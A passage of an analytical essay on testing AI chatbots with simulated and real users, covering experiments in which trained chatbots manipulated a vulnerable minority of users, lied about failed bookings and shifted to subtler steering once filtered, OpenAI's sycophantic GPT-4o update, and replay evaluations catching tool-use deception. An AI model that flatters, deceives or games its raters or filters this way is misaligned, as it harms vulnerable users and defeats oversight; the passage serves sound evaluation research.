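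The differences between groups of people are harder to explain away, since everyone did tasks from the same set. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated user also matched the second group less closely, with an average error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the first. A check with new people may therefore miss problems that other customers will encounter if the developer recruits only people who write much like the simulator.

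### How fidelity changes what a comparison can reveal

Developers can use a simulator's leniency to detect exploitation. If an agent learns to please a patient, polite simulator in ways that would annoy a customer, new human raters will score it lower than the simulator does. The change in this gap during training matters more than its size, because a lenient simulator gives every agent high scores. Suppose the simulator rates an agent 70 out of 100 before training and 90 afterwards, while people's ratings rise from 60 to 62. The gap has grown from 10 points to 28, and 18 of the 20 points gained in simulation are missing from people's ratings. The agent has probably learned to exploit errors specific to the simulator.

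This comparison would have missed the manipulation in the choice game. A developer who saw 76.4% with the model and 70% with people would have concluded, correctly, that the model was a good one. But the adversary had raised both figures by at least 20 points, which the researchers could see only because they had balanced the rewards and knew that a neutral schedule should give about 50%. A developer who trains a travel assistant has no such baseline for customer satisfaction.

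Making a simulator more faithful narrows the gap further. If an adversary doesn't get the behaviour its designers want from people, Dezfouli and colleagues suggest adding the new data to the model, training the adversary again and repeating. They expect this would often succeed. A conscientious developer would do much the same to repair an inaccurate simulator. As with the transport designs, people would then miss a larger share of the exploits that remain.

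Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, provide evidence that behaviour learned with a simulated user carries over to people better when the simulator is more realistic. They trained assistants with various simulated users and had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. People preferred the assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the one trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages 58.1% of the time. This may well reflect better help, but we can't tell from preferences alone whether the help was better or only looked better.

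Suh and colleagues also found a way to expose some model-specific behaviour without recruiting anyone. When the role-playing simulator played the user, the two assistants scored almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. When the fitted simulator played the user, the assistant trained on role-play scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. Swapping simulators can reveal that an agent has adapted to one simulator's quirks, but it won't reveal a weakness that both simulators have learned from people.

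A faithful simulator does help developers look for such weaknesses directly, because the tactics it reveals are more likely to work on people. But the scores from the simulator and from people may agree, so developers have to examine what the agent is doing, as Dezfouli and colleagues did when they found rewards placed where nobody would collect them.

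## Chatbots trained on simulated users, a few of them easy to exploit

Misbehavior is harder to find in an agent's actions when it affects only a few people. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one version, they made only 2% of the users easy to exploit, and the chatbot learned to treat those users differently from everyone else.

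The users were programs, so this is simulator exploitation. But they simulated people with common weaknesses, and most of the tactics the chatbots learned would count as manipulation if used on a live judge.

### Four kinds of conversation

The main chatbot was Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to new simulated users, and a language model that took the user's point of view rated its messages from 1 to 10. Out of every 160 conversations, the ten best-rated counted as thumbs-up and the ten worst-rated as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot towards the first group and away from the second. At first they made every user "gameable", meaning that the chatbot could get good feedback from them by harmful means.

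In the therapy setting, users describe a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft, and they like a chatbot that supports what they want to do. One user, a pharmacist who spends too much on scratch cards, is thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for more. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her how to avoid notice.

In the advice setting, users ask whether to try something new, such as smoking, and another program estimates how likely they are to do it after reading the chatbot's reply. Those who go ahead have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The researchers admit that this setup is unrealistic.

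In the booking setting, the tool always fails, but users can't see the failure and tend to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentions it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In the political setting, the chatbot inferred users' opinions from their questions. It already agreed with them often before training, and after training it endorsed even extreme views.

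A fresh evaluator would easily catch the exploit in the pharmacist's conversation, because anyone who reads it can see that the advice is bad. The false booking is a shared error, like the travel assistant's.

### Two users in a hundred

Most people who ask for help with an addiction probably don't want to hear that stealing is clever, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of gameable and other users. The chatbot received notes on each user, much like the memory that some commercial chatbots keep. The notes gave gameable users a trait such as unusual trust in the chatbot's advice, and described the others as people who made their own decisions. These other users rewarded appropriate advice.

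Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising the other 98% properly. It treated gameable users about as badly as when they were more common. In a post about the work, Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of gameable conversations matters more than their share, just as a language model can learn about Paris without 5% of its training data being about Paris. If they are right, a larger service is at greater risk. The most exploitable 0.1% of ten million users is still 10,000 people, which may be enough for a chatbot to learn from.

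The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the starting model on three standard tests. In the first, the model answers quiz questions with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is…", to measure how far the hint sways it. In the second, it comments on a poem or argument that the user claims to like or dislike. The third measures how offensive the model is when it completes unfinished sentences. The tests didn't reveal the chatbot's harmful behaviour, which depended on cues about the user that were missing from the tests.

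The tests could even be falsely reassuring. When the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the therapy training, the chatbot scored better on the tests but remained about as harmful. Raising the share of those examples to as much as 75% of the training data didn't solve the problem.

Some test scores did get worse when every user was gameable. Micah Carroll, one of the two lead researchers, admitted in comments posted as micahcarroll that the paper had been wrong to call one of these changes small. So the tests were least useful when the chatbot targeted only a few people. Carroll guessed that the tests would show much more harm if they included the traits of gameable users. In reply to a similar suggestion, the team thought it would be practical for a developer to run such tests regularly with every user's stored notes, but expected them to miss some of the harm.

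### Whether the notes gave the answer away

One critic objected that the chatbot hadn't really learned to identify gullible users, because it was "directly told if that user is easily manipulable". Carroll agreed that this was a poor design choice, but argued that telling a chatbot who is gullible isn't the same as telling it whom to manipulate. After safety training, a warning that somebody is easily led should make it more careful, at least at first. The simulated users were also gullible in only one direction. They gave a thumbs-up to encouragement, but a chatbot that confronted them with hard truths could not persuade them to give it one.

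The team's follow-up experiments largely support this reply. Half the users were gameable, and other clues replaced the notes about gullibility. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to exploit the users who liked red faster than it had with the original notes. In another, it had no notes and only faint clues in what users wrote. It struggled to tell the two groups apart after one exchange but did so easily after two exchanges.

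In the hardest version, both groups sent identical opening messages, so the chatbot had to find out whom it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Such poor targeting is much easier to detect. If the same rates held with only 2% gameable users, about 21% of all conversations would be harmful, although the researchers expect the rates to change with the mixture. No follow-up combined faint clues with a tiny minority of gameable users, so the evidence for precise targeting of 2% of users comes from the version with explicit notes.

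In milder cases such as overspending, the language model that measured harm didn't count encouragement as harmful unless it could see a note saying that the user was gullible. The researchers estimate that this limited the measured rate of harm to about 85%. A human reviewer who reads the conversations without the notes might make the same mistake.

### How many conversations to read

Williams and colleagues conclude that someone needs to inspect the chatbot's answers to the kinds of input it saw in training, and that only its developer can do this. Even a large general test run by an outsider will miss a behaviour that none of its prompts trigger. A developer who used simulated users could give an auditor all of them. Conversations with live users are private, so they are much harder to share.

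Even with the right conversations, the developer has to find the bad ones. Suppose that a share p of transcripts are bad and that a reviewer recognises a bad transcript with probability r. The chance of catching at least one in n random transcripts is:

1 − (1 − p × r)ⁿ

If 2% of transcripts are bad and the reviewer always recognises them, reading 149 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the reviewer recognises only half of the bad ones, it takes 299 transcripts, and if they recognise one in ten, it takes about 1,500. A company could easily read 149 transcripts, so rarity isn't much of an obstacle when the harm is as blatant as advice on stealing medicine. Recognition is the greater difficulty, because a reviewer who can't tell a false booking confirmation from a real one won't catch the false ones however many transcripts they read.

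Catching one bad transcript also doesn't reveal the pattern. A sample of 149 transcripts would contain about three bad ones on average. If the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, that adds about seven false alarms. The three bad answers could easily pass for ordinary mistakes until someone notices that the users in those transcripts had similar notes.

### Changing only the user

Replay can test that suspicion directly. The researchers gave the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users two users who differed only in their character traits, and compared its answers. In similar checks on a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users, adding even a short description of gameable traits reliably made its advice harmful. When a trait has such a strong effect, a reviewer can learn more from a few such pairs than from hundreds of random transcripts, because the reviewer doesn't have to wait for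 a gameable user to appear.

The developer of a chatbot trained on live users can make the same comparison, because that chatbot is also a program. But with a simulated user, the developer can also have the same user rate both answers afresh. This shows whether the harmful answer earns a higher rating, and therefore whether training would continue to reinforce it.

The reviewer still has to change the right trait. The researchers knew to compare red with blue because they had chosen the colours. A company with live users probably wouldn't think to compare colours, though it could search its logs for traits that often accompany bad advice.

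Asking the chatbot for its reasons was less reliable. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's benefit. In one test, it had information that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, but it concluded that the doctors were wrong. It sometimes wrote openly about manipulating the user, which someone reviewing the reasoning could catch. But the instructions pushed it very hard to explain its motives, so reasoning written without such instructions might reveal less.

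### Filtering the training data

Other people can often recognise these conversations as harmful, so a developer might try to remove them before the chatbot learns from them. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, do this with several sets of instructions. This filtering often reduced the harm, but no set of instructions worked well in every setting.

In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter could see the error message, and its instructions said that the user couldn't see it and that hiding errors was deceptive. But asking whether someone really wants to visit New York in bad weather isn't a lie, and the filter often let such remarks through. This could happen without the chatbot trying to evade the filter, because once lying no longer earned a reward, training reinforced the next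 most successful behaviour.

The new behaviour is harder to detect. Users would probably discover a false booking eventually, as the researchers point out, but someone who has decided not to travel may never have a reason to complain.

The filter failed differently in the therapy setting. It caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned from those that passed. If slightly indulgent answers consistently earn better ratings than firm ones, training can push the chatbot towards answers more indulgent than any it has learned from directly. Eventually the filter rejected almost every therapy conversation. This would have been an obvious warning to a developer who tracked the rejection rate, but one who only discarded the rejected conversations could have missed it. The warning would also be much weaker if only 2% of users were gameable, because a perfect filter would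 then reject at most about 2% of conversations.

### The same settings with eleven models

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) extended the experiment to 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It used the therapy, advice and political settings, and made half the users gameable. The therapy chatbot still received notes about users' traits. In the other two settings, the chatbot had to infer traits from how users wrote, including how much they seemed to want approval.

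The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users. This gap tended to be smaller for larger models in the therapy setting (rank correlation with model size of −0.84), but wider for larger models in the advice (0.81) and political (0.72) settings.

To find out why, they gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one. Describing the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and greater targeting. When they also added explicit notes about vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style, the results came close to those in the therapy setting. Larger models seem better at both heeding explicit warnings and exploiting subtle hints. This supports Carroll's argument that the original notes made exploitation harder to learn. It is also a reason to worry about real users, whose vulnerability may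 show only in how they write.

The larger models with safety training showed little or no targeting in the therapy setting, so the original result isn't inevitable. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited gameable users, which suggests that safety training, rather than size, protected the larger models. The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same message, so a model could learn a harmful answer only if it wrote one among those five. In the original method, a rare harmful answer could enter training if it was among the ten best out of 160 different conversations.

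Neither existing tests nor the models' early behaviour reliably predicted exploitation. Of seven safety benchmarks, the one for sycophancy best predicted targeting, but it was a strong predictor only in the advice setting. The researchers also sampled 100 answers per setting from the models before training, and concluded that such samples couldn't show which models would later exploit users. Three models from the same family started with no targeting in the therapy setting, yet one of them ended up worse than the two smallest models in the family. An audit that starts from what an agent already does, as Lyu and colleagues' did, might have found no problem to correct.

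People could recognise the harm when they saw the relevant conversations. The three researchers rated 150 answers without knowing the automated evaluator's scores. Its scores matched their ratings almost as closely as their ratings matched one another's (0.79 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the researchers didn't compare the simulated users' ratings with real people's, so it isn't clear how often real users would reward the same answers.

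### Who is harmed, and when

Williams and colleagues tested their chatbots on simulated users because, they say, repeatedly releasing chatbots and collecting feedback from real users would be very costly and might raise ethical problems. In the therapy setting, it almost certainly would, because a chatbot would have to encourage a person with a gambling addiction to gamble before the researchers could learn whether the person approved. With simulated users, no real person risks losing their savings. Some people think very detailed simulations of a person might themselves matter morally, which would make even this kind of testing less innocent.

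Even lower-stakes experiments on people can be controversial. In 2025, a dispute arose over an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers had secretly tested AI persuasion on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but considered the work important enough to justify it. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the moderators' reply: "It is not necessary to experiment on non-consenting human subjects." The university defended the project, calling it valuable and its risks minimal.

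Asking for consent would address the moderators' objection, but people who know that a chatbot may manipulate them will probably be more careful than usual. Researchers can also lower the stakes, as in the game where people chose between two squares for a few cents, but this can't show how a chatbot would affect someone with an addiction. Williams and colleagues cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence that similar effects occur with real people. Stories were later found to be missing from that experiment, so it supports their claim less strongly than they supposed.

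Simulation prevents harm during the study, but if the developer misses the exploit and releases the chatbot, the harm is only postponed. On a service with a million users, 2% is 20,000 people. Simulated users can be unrealistic, and *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) found that some asked a coding agent for extra work that the real user had never requested. But the danger doesn't depend entirely on their realism, because a chatbot that has learned to encourage trusting people to gamble may do so whether they give it a thumbs-up because they wanted permission or complain because they wanted help to stop.

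## A ChatGPT update that users rated well and OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbot flattered people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. Yet the users who tried it before the release had liked it, and it had passed almost every check.

### From the ratings to the release

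The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

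A small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. At 30%, the flattering answer leads by the same margin. Raising the weight of ratings from 20% to 24% leaves the frank answer ahead, but a second increase of the same size puts the flattering one ahead, so testing each change separately would miss the problem.

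The chatbot may have learned from people directly or from a program that imitated them. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' ratings. If so, the chatbot was trained against a fixed model of users, which had learned from live users' reactions to earlier versions. The reward model and the live users would then have shared an error, since users in the trial also liked the flattery. Lambert also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. A different judge would have less reason to enjoy flattery aimed at the person who wrote the prompt.

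Before release, OpenAI tested the model offline on stored questions covering maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but they were misleading because none of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so passing them gave little evidence of whether the model flattered people.

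The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and analysts compare their ratings and habits with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They report that users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

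This result was also misleading. Training had rewarded users' approval, so Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about inspectors applies to the trial. Adding more users would have made the result more precise without correcting it.

Only the expert testers noticed a problem, and accounts differ on whether they identified it as sycophancy. OpenAI says that some of them felt the model was slightly off, but that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

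The testers had two advantages over the trial users. They knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which says the models should not flatter people. They were also assessing the chatbot, whereas many users wanted help with their own plans and problems.

OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial had responded well. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's account, considers this the biggest mistake. It looks like one in hindsight, but OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Lambert points out that models often seem odd and that it can be very hard to say what is off about them. If testers feel uneasy about many releases, their unease is a poor reason to stop one. OpenAI has since promised to block releases on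 the basis of such judgements, even when trial results look good.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected. The company changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

### The people who complained

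Many of the complaints that reporters quoted came from people who were testing the chatbot or making fun of it. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot said it had potential. VentureBeat (2025) describes another user who asked about their own IQ in deliberately misspelled English, and the chatbot estimated 130 to 145. Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* mentions that the chatbot praised a user who claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley by sacrificing several animals.

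Other people were flattered in ordinary use but were not fooled. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the writer Tim Urban, who joked about feeling like Mark Twain after asking for feedback on a manuscript. One X user said their sister, who had no technical background, found it hard to trust the chatbot because it validated everything.

A few people complained about conversations that weren't their own. One Reddit user's friend was asking ChatGPT about relationship problems. The user wrote that the chatbot used to be good at this but now endorsed every negative thought and told the friend to break up. The friend doesn't seem to have complained.

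So most of these complaints came from people the chatbot had flattered, but hardly any came from people who had clearly believed the flattery. These users complained because the flattery hadn't worked on them, unlike the traveller with a false booking, who complains because the deception worked. Reporters mostly quoted public posts, which overrepresent confident users with an audience, and OpenAI hasn't published the private feedback it received that weekend. Some people may have acted on bad advice and complained later.

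The update drew a lot of criticism within days, which is still odd given that users had preferred it in a trial. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan also quotes, compared it to New Coke, which beat the original recipe in taste tests but provoked a backlash when it replaced it. On this explanation, people prefer a flattering answer in a side-by-side comparison but get sick of flattery when every answer contains it. However, users in OpenAI's trial were also more likely to come back daily, which doesn't suggest they were sick of it, though the trial may have been too short for that to happen.

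Another possibility is that most users liked the update and a minority hated it. If 60 users in 100 rate a chatbot slightly higher and five hate it, the average rating can rise while the five post screenshots on social media. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the backlash to OpenAI's "most vocal users", which fits this explanation. Ratings from the days after the release might settle the question, but OpenAI's account doesn't include them.

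OpenAI plans to add an optional trial before releases for people who want to give direct feedback. This seems sensible, because these volunteers are probably more like the people who complained than a random sample of users would be.

### What a milder or more selective version would have produced

Complaints surfaced quickly, partly because anyone could check them. A person who saw a screenshot of the chatbot praising a ridiculous idea could type in another and get similar praise. The absurdity was obvious without explanation, and the change was sudden enough for regular users to notice. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so complaints from a small fraction of them were enough to alert the company.

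If one in a million of a chatbot's 500 million users posts a convincing example of flattery each week, that gives 500 examples a week. If the chatbot flatters only the 2% of users who are most receptive to it, and they are a hundred times less likely to object, those 10 million users would produce one example every ten weeks. These rates are invented, but selective flattery would reduce both the number of people who see the behaviour and the share of them who mind.

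The few remaining complaints would also be less convincing. If a real chatbot singled out certain users, as the chatbots trained on simulated users did, a sceptic who repeated the prompt from a screenshot would get a good answer and might conclude that somebody had faked the screenshot. OpenAI would have the conversation and any stored notes about the user, but would need a reason to look at them.

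There is some real evidence about a milder version, because OpenAI had already released one. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* includes a post from 18 April, a week before the release finished, that calls ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, which dated from late March, was one of those updates. OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding.

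Because of the outcry, OpenAI withdrew the most flattering version, but it left a less flattering one in place. The people who had written to Altman about the chatbot in March were delighted with it, and harm that people rate favourably for months doesn't produce this kind of outcry.

Esben Kran, who founded the safety research firm Apart Research, told VentureBeat he was worried that companies would now do the same thing "without the public noticing". Kran seems to mean a deliberate strategy. Lambert thinks the April update was a training and evaluation error, and OpenAI's account supports that. The outcome Kran fears could also happen unintentionally. If a developer keeps rewarding good ratings and rejects only the versions whose flattery testers recognise, the remaining versions may flatter people in ways testers don't recognise. Something similar happened with the simulated booking assistant,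 which learned to talk users out of their trips after a filter stopped it from lying.

### Whether a test would have caught it

The evidence mostly suggests that the offline tests missed the sycophancy because OpenAI had never included questions to detect it, rather than because a stored set of questions is a bad way to do so. OpenAI says it had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although the Model Spec prohibited the behaviour and staff had discussed the risk. It decided to add one after the rollback.

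Tests for sycophancy already existed. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), published six weeks before the update, provided 660 prompts for detecting manipulative behaviour, including sycophancy. Even a crude test would probably have worked, such as giving the old and new versions 50 terrible business ideas and counting how many each praised. Members of the public did roughly this by hand over a weekend.

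OpenAI says its offline tests of behaviour looked particularly good, which supports the more pessimistic explanation. It did have related tests, then, but it doesn't explain how it scored them. If it used an automated judge that favoured warm, encouraging answers, the update's flattery may have raised the scores, much as Wang and colleagues suspected of the judge in Arena-Hard.

sjadler (2025), in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, asks what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. The writer, who had led the company's testing for dangerous capabilities, thinks that it should have had such tests but that this is "only part of the story". For the April update, the answer is probably that a test would have shown a clear increase, although a comparison with the March version would have understated the problem because that version was already sycophantic.

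A test could easily have missed more selective behaviour. OpenAI found that stored memories about a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Lambert points out that to test for this, the company would need invented users who cover the whole range of normal use, which is almost impossible. For much the same reason, the standard sycophancy tests missed the chatbot that targeted 2% of simulated users.

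A test result also has to affect the decision to release. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception at the time, but used them more to track progress than to stop releases. Since the expert testers' doubts didn't stop this update, we can't assume that a moderately bad sycophancy score would have.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can avoid simulating users by reusing conversations with real ones. Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who led the experiments with simulated users, later worked on this method at OpenAI. With Cameron Raymond, they described it in December 2025 as "production evaluations". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a fuller study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues published in June 2026, compared the method's forecasts with what happened after four releases in the GPT-5 series.

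They take a random sample of recent conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data, and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then look for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use, and a separate audit looks for new kinds. If 20 replies in 100,000 show a behaviour, they forecast that it will occur at that rate after release. They can later check the forecast by running the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

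This method keeps the recorded conversation the same and changes the agent, unlike the replay of a frozen judge. It therefore works for an agent trained on live people, and a bad reply harms nobody because the user never sees it. But the developer doesn't learn how that user would have rated the reply, so replay can show that the new model flatters people more but not whether they like it.

The forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right. The researchers compared them with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases where both methods applied and a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. Replay was wrong only about sexual content from GPT-5.2. Both methods predicted that it would become less common, but it rose from 53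 to 89 cases per 100,000 replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5.

Replay would also have revealed a behaviour that nobody had written a test for. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which the researchers call calculator hacking. When they later replayed conversations from before the model's release, the automated audit found the behaviour. This is encouraging, since the lack of a test was OpenAI's main problem in April 2025. But it is only one example, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it.

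The method had some bad misses with GPT-5.4, the one release for which the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the results.

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

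The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, but the other three predicted decreases in rates that increased. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as predicted. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. They found this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the real rates but sometimes didn't. They suspect the main cause was the software that generated the replies, and they have since changed it. Tool use is harder to reproduce, because a model may search a web page or edit a file that has changed since the original conversation.

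None of the 20 behaviours is sycophancy, so these results don't directly show whether replay would have caught the April update. It probably would have, if OpenAI had looked for flattery. A reviewer could have compared the old and new replies to a few hundred ordinary messages, and should have noticed a change obvious enough to annoy people within two days. An automated grader would also have worked, provided it didn't favour flattering replies. Replay may be less reliable for subtler cases, since its forecast was weak for emotional reliance, perhaps the closest of the 20 behaviours to sycophancy.

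Replay has a clearer advantage over a general test when a chatbot targets a minority of users. If 2% of real users are easy to exploit, about 2,000 of 100,000 randomly chosen conversations should involve them, and nobody has to guess what those users are like. Someone still has to recognise the bad replies, and OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000.

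The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of the examples in each set of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these chats were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. With this accuracy, an outsider could notice a large change in a common behaviour but could not rule out a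 problem.

The replays also stop after one new reply. The researchers tried continuing conversations for longer, but this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. However, those forecasts concern faults that a grader can find in a single reply, and a user may come to depend on a chatbot through hundreds of replies that each look acceptable.

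## Harmful conversations that users rated favourably

The case for live judges assumes that people manipulated by an AI system eventually find out and complain. Most of those who complained about OpenAI's sycophantic update hadn't believed its flattery, so we learn little from them about people who believe such flattery. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such people in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and examined how users had rated conversations of that kind.

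### Sorting the conversations

The researchers say a conversation disempowers someone if it leaves them with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or with actions that go against their values. They could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mainly graded the potential for each kind of harm, from none to severe. For beliefs, the potential is mild if the chatbot lets a wrong statistic pass, moderate if it validates a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion about a government plot. For value judgements and actions, the grade depends more on the user. It is severe if the user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance, or hands over decisions in many parts of life.

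The main sample was 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger model graded the rest. When checked against human labels, more than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level. The rates are rough because this is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

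About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for distorted beliefs, and the other two kinds were rarer. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270), but none of distorted value judgements. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking advice has little reason to go back to the conversation and say so.

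### Thumbs up and thumbs down

To study approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings among harmful conversations with the share among all rated conversations.

| What the conversation distorted | Moderate or severe potential for harm | Signs that the harm had happened |
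|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Far below average |
| Actions | Above average | Far below average |

This is probably because people complain when they come to regret something. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, saw the result, and wrote things like "I regretted it instantly". A user who still believes the police are watching them has nothing to regret, and may be grateful to the chatbot for taking them seriously.

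In one group of about 50 conversations, users had acted on false beliefs that Claude had validated. They had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Some had lost money or got into legal trouble, yet most still held the belief. Unlike the traveller with a false booking, someone who believes in a conspiracy can blame each new misfortune on the conspirators, so the damage may strengthen the belief.

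Suppose 1,000 people act on a chatbot's bad advice. If half of them realise it was bad, half of those blame the chatbot, and a tenth of those report it, the company gets 25 complaints. If only one in a hundred realises the advice was bad, and the other rates stay the same, the company should expect less than one complaint.

However, the way the researchers identified harm partly explains the pattern. They recognised distorted actions and value judgements largely by expressions of regret, and somebody who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. They recognised distorted beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. The grades for potential distortion have a similar problem, since a user who says they trust only Claude's ethical guidance clearly likes Claude and can be expected to rate it highly. The result for potentially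 distorted beliefs is the most informative of the six because that grade depends mainly on what Claude wrote.

Even that result doesn't show that people prefer harmful answers, because users rated whole conversations and a thumbs-up may have been for a useful answer elsewhere. Users also couldn't compare the conversation with what a better chatbot would have written, and those who rate conversations may be unusual. Experiments can provide that comparison. The Transmitter describes research published in *Science* in 2026 in which participants trusted sycophantic replies more, were more likely to return to them, and often called the models that wrote them "objective" or "fair".

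Sharma and colleagues also ran a comparison with a frozen judge, one of Anthropic's reward models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They invented 360 conversations that invited a disempowering answer, such as a request for a moral verdict, and had Claude write 32 answers to each. The reward model then picked the best. The share of disempowering answers among its picks changed little when it had more answers to choose from. So it didn't show the strong preference for such answers that one might expect from users' ratings, but it wouldn't have discouraged them either. Another Claude model decided which answers were disempowering, and it sometimes graded answers differently for no apparent reason, so the researchers caution that the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured.

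### Comparing randomly assigned groups

Potential harm became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models at about that time, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed people, whether different people had started using Claude, or whether users had become more willing to confide in it.

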